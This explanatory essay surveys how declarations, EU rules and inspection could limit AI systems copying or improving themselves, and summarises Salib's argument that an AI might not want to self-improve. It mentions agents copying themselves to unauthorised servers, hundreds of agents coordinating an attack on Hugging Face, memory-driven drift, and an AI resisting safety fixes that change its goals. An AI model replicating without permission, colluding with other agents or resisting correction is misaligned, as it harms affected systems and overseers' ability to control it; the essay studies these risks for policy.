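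### Statements without legal force

Public declarations address copying and self-improvement more directly than most laws do. In the 2017 Asilomar principles, AI researchers and others called for strict safety and control measures, but not a ban, on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

At a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Their statement also covers an AI system that creates a different system of similar or greater ability, so an agent could not get around the rule by writing a successor instead of editing itself.

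The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, includes a possible ban on AI systems autonomously copying themselves. It includes no similar ban on self-improvement, and it stresses that listing a red line is not a call to make it law. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 but left them to choose the limits.

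Applying three of these statements, as worded, to ordinary cases shows how much they differ. The results are interpretations, since no court or regulator has had to apply any of the statements.

| Event | Asilomar principle | Beijing statement | World Economic Forum's possible ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent saves a skill that skips a scan | Probably not covered | Covered if saving a skill counts as improvement and nobody approved it | Not covered |
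| An agent copies itself to a rented server without permission | Covered if its developers designed it to multiply rapidly | Covered | Covered |
| Hosting software starts more copies of an agent when demand rises | Probably not covered | Depends on whether approval given in advance is explicit enough | Probably not covered, because the agent does not act on its own |
| A researcher tells a model to train a better successor | Requires strict controls if progress could be rapid | Allowed with explicit approval and assistance | Not covered |

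The Beijing statement covers the most, but its strength depends on how "approval" is interpreted. An operator might approve each change, or might approve an automated check once and then let it pass hundreds of changes a day. Both could satisfy the wording, although the second leaves almost every decision to software.

A World Economic Forum article proposes that a good red line should be clear, describe obviously unacceptable behaviour and apply everywhere. A ban on AI systems copying themselves to a stranger's machine without permission meets all three criteria fairly well. A ban on self-improvement meets them less well, because the term also covers an agent that saves a note about a broken test. Banning every lasting change an agent makes to itself would prohibit useful products, while banning only dangerous changes would leave people to argue about which changes are dangerous.

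### Deciding what counts as "itself"

A rule against an AI system modifying itself has to define what counts as part of the system. If the rule covers only the weights, an agent can still change its memory and skills. If it covers everything that influences the agent's behaviour, it also covers the company documents that the agent reads and might edit every hour as part of its job.

Regulators could list the protected parts of each product, such as the weights, scaffold code, instruction file, installed skills and persistent memory. They would still need a rule for successors, since an agent can start a new agent without changing any listed part.

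Copying is similarly hard to define, because a backup, a second instance on a busy server and an independent agent on a stolen machine may contain identical files. They differ in who authorised the copy and who can stop it, so a workable definition would have to include both facts. The operator would need to record them, because inspectors could not work them out from the files.

### Inspecting private development

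Outsiders know little about how a product changes before it reaches the market. According to Schnurr, the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory experiment with a self-modifying agent may therefore fall outside the Act's rules on AI systems, yet it can do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal security test, shows. A rule like California's, which covers the internal use of models, addresses this danger better, though it relies mainly on the developer's own reports.

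The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems within the Act's scope whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office's staff may enter business premises, copy records, question employees and demand explanations of a system, and the office can appoint outside experts. It is not responsible for medical devices and other regulated products, so it would not handle the hospital example.

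Inspectors could compare the hashes of running files with those of the approved version. This would reveal undeclared edits on the machines they examined, but not on machines the developer had not disclosed. If a developer runs 1,000 machines and inspectors examine 50 at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding an undeclared self-modifying agent when 20 machines run one, and a 5% chance when only one machine does.

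Inspection should work better for large training runs than for small edits, because retraining a leading model takes many machines and leaves records of the computing power used. A change to an instruction file takes a few kilobytes on one machine, and someone can reverse it before inspectors arrive. For such changes, regulators would depend on logs that neither the agent nor the developer could quietly alter. They could, for example, require the developer to send a hash of each day's log to an outside body.

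The World Economic Forum's writers want developers to give strong assurance before release. A developer might submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. The writers call formal proof the best standard for software, but the difficulties of proving a change safe would apply here too. They also propose continuous monitoring and automatic shutdown if a system crosses a red line. To contain replication, shutdown would have to happen before a copy reached a machine the developer did not control.

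### Open weights and competition

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, but the law can still apply to people who modify it. Schnurr explains that a company may itself become the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This works for a business with customers and an address, but is of little use against an anonymous person in another country or a copy running on hijacked household devices.

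A ban on publishing weights would not affect models that are already public, and it would stop outside researchers from examining new ones as closely as they can now. The World Economic Forum mentions differences between jurisdictions as a general obstacle to enforcement. This obstacle is greatest where copies can cross borders in minutes.

Competition makes breaking the rules more tempting. If an illegal shortcut earned a developer an extra $50 million and regulators detected one such breach in five, a $1 million fine would cost the developer $200,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $250 million to make the shortcut unprofitable, unless the developer also feared losing customers, permission to sell or the trust of its staff.

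The AI Office may impose periodic payments to make a company submit to an inspection or obey an order. These can be up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover, and the total grows the longer the company delays. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion a year, the maximum would be about $2.7 million per day. Such payments discourage delay, but the office must already suspect a problem before it can order anything.

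Company frameworks are especially vulnerable to competitive pressure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Each developer may want a limit on self-improvement but be unwilling to accept one alone. A legal limit that applied to all developers would remove part of this problem, if they believed regulators would detect rivals who broke it.

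### Whether AI systems would want to improve themselves

Many arguments for strict limits assume that a capable AI system would try to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) disputes this, arguing that an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reasons that a very capable AI might threaten people. Salib says readers can treat an AI's "fears" and "reasons" as metaphors, since his argument needs only a system that acts as if it had them.

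Salib illustrates the point with an AI trained to produce paper clips. Training rewarded it for bending metal, so it came to value bending rather than the paper clips themselves. It considers building a more capable successor with the same training goal. The successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and come to value casting instead. It would produce more paper clips, but the first AI would see this as a waste of metal. If the first AI foresaw this, it would not build the successor or retrain itself into one.

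Exact copies may not solve the problem. If an AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, an exact copy would compete with it for metal. Salib thinks such goals are likely because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. He considers faster hardware a safer form of improvement, but notes that it would take many visible steps in the physical world and might still change the AI's priorities.

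An AI's behaviour would then depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved version with its current goals.

| Which ability appears first | What the AI would do, according to Salib | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | Wait until it has the other two abilities | Low |
| Improving itself, then recognising the risk | Improve itself, then stop until it can align a successor | Moderate |
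| Improving itself, then aligning a successor | Improve itself without stopping | High |
| Aligning a successor | Improve itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AI systems to become able to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, to improve themselves next, and to solve alignment last. He argues that self-improvement requires, among other things, the knowledge needed to recognise the risk, and that an AI must understand the risk before it can solve alignment. He predicts that if AI systems could decide, progress would slow for a time once they reached roughly human ability. He concludes that regulation should pay more attention to other dangers, not that it is unnecessary.

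The argument is strongest for an AI with stable goals that is deciding whether to create a much more capable replacement. Limits on self-modification mostly address other kinds of failure. The customer-service agent began to grant unreasonable refunds because of what it had stored in memory, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code because researchers had instructed it to.

Neither system needed a desire to become more capable, so their conduct is not evidence against Salib's account of that desire. But his account gives little reassurance about drift or about changes that people order. People have commercial reasons to order such changes, and a developer can instruct a model to help build its successor whether or not the model would have chosen to.

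Salib recognises that competition could produce improvements that no individual AI wants, and he suggests that AI systems might cooperate to resist this more easily than people can. Limits on code sharing make such cooperation harder. But an operator could not safely let agents coordinate privately and trust them to do so only for this purpose, given that hundreds of agents used a message board to organise the attack on Hugging Face.

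If Salib is right that an AI would protect its current goals from an improved successor, the AI would have the same reason to resist a safety fix that changed those goals. Locking its files against its own edits would not prevent this resistance. The operator would also need to be able to replace the model or its instructions without the AI's cooperation. Regulators could test this by asking the operator to restore an earlier version while they watched.
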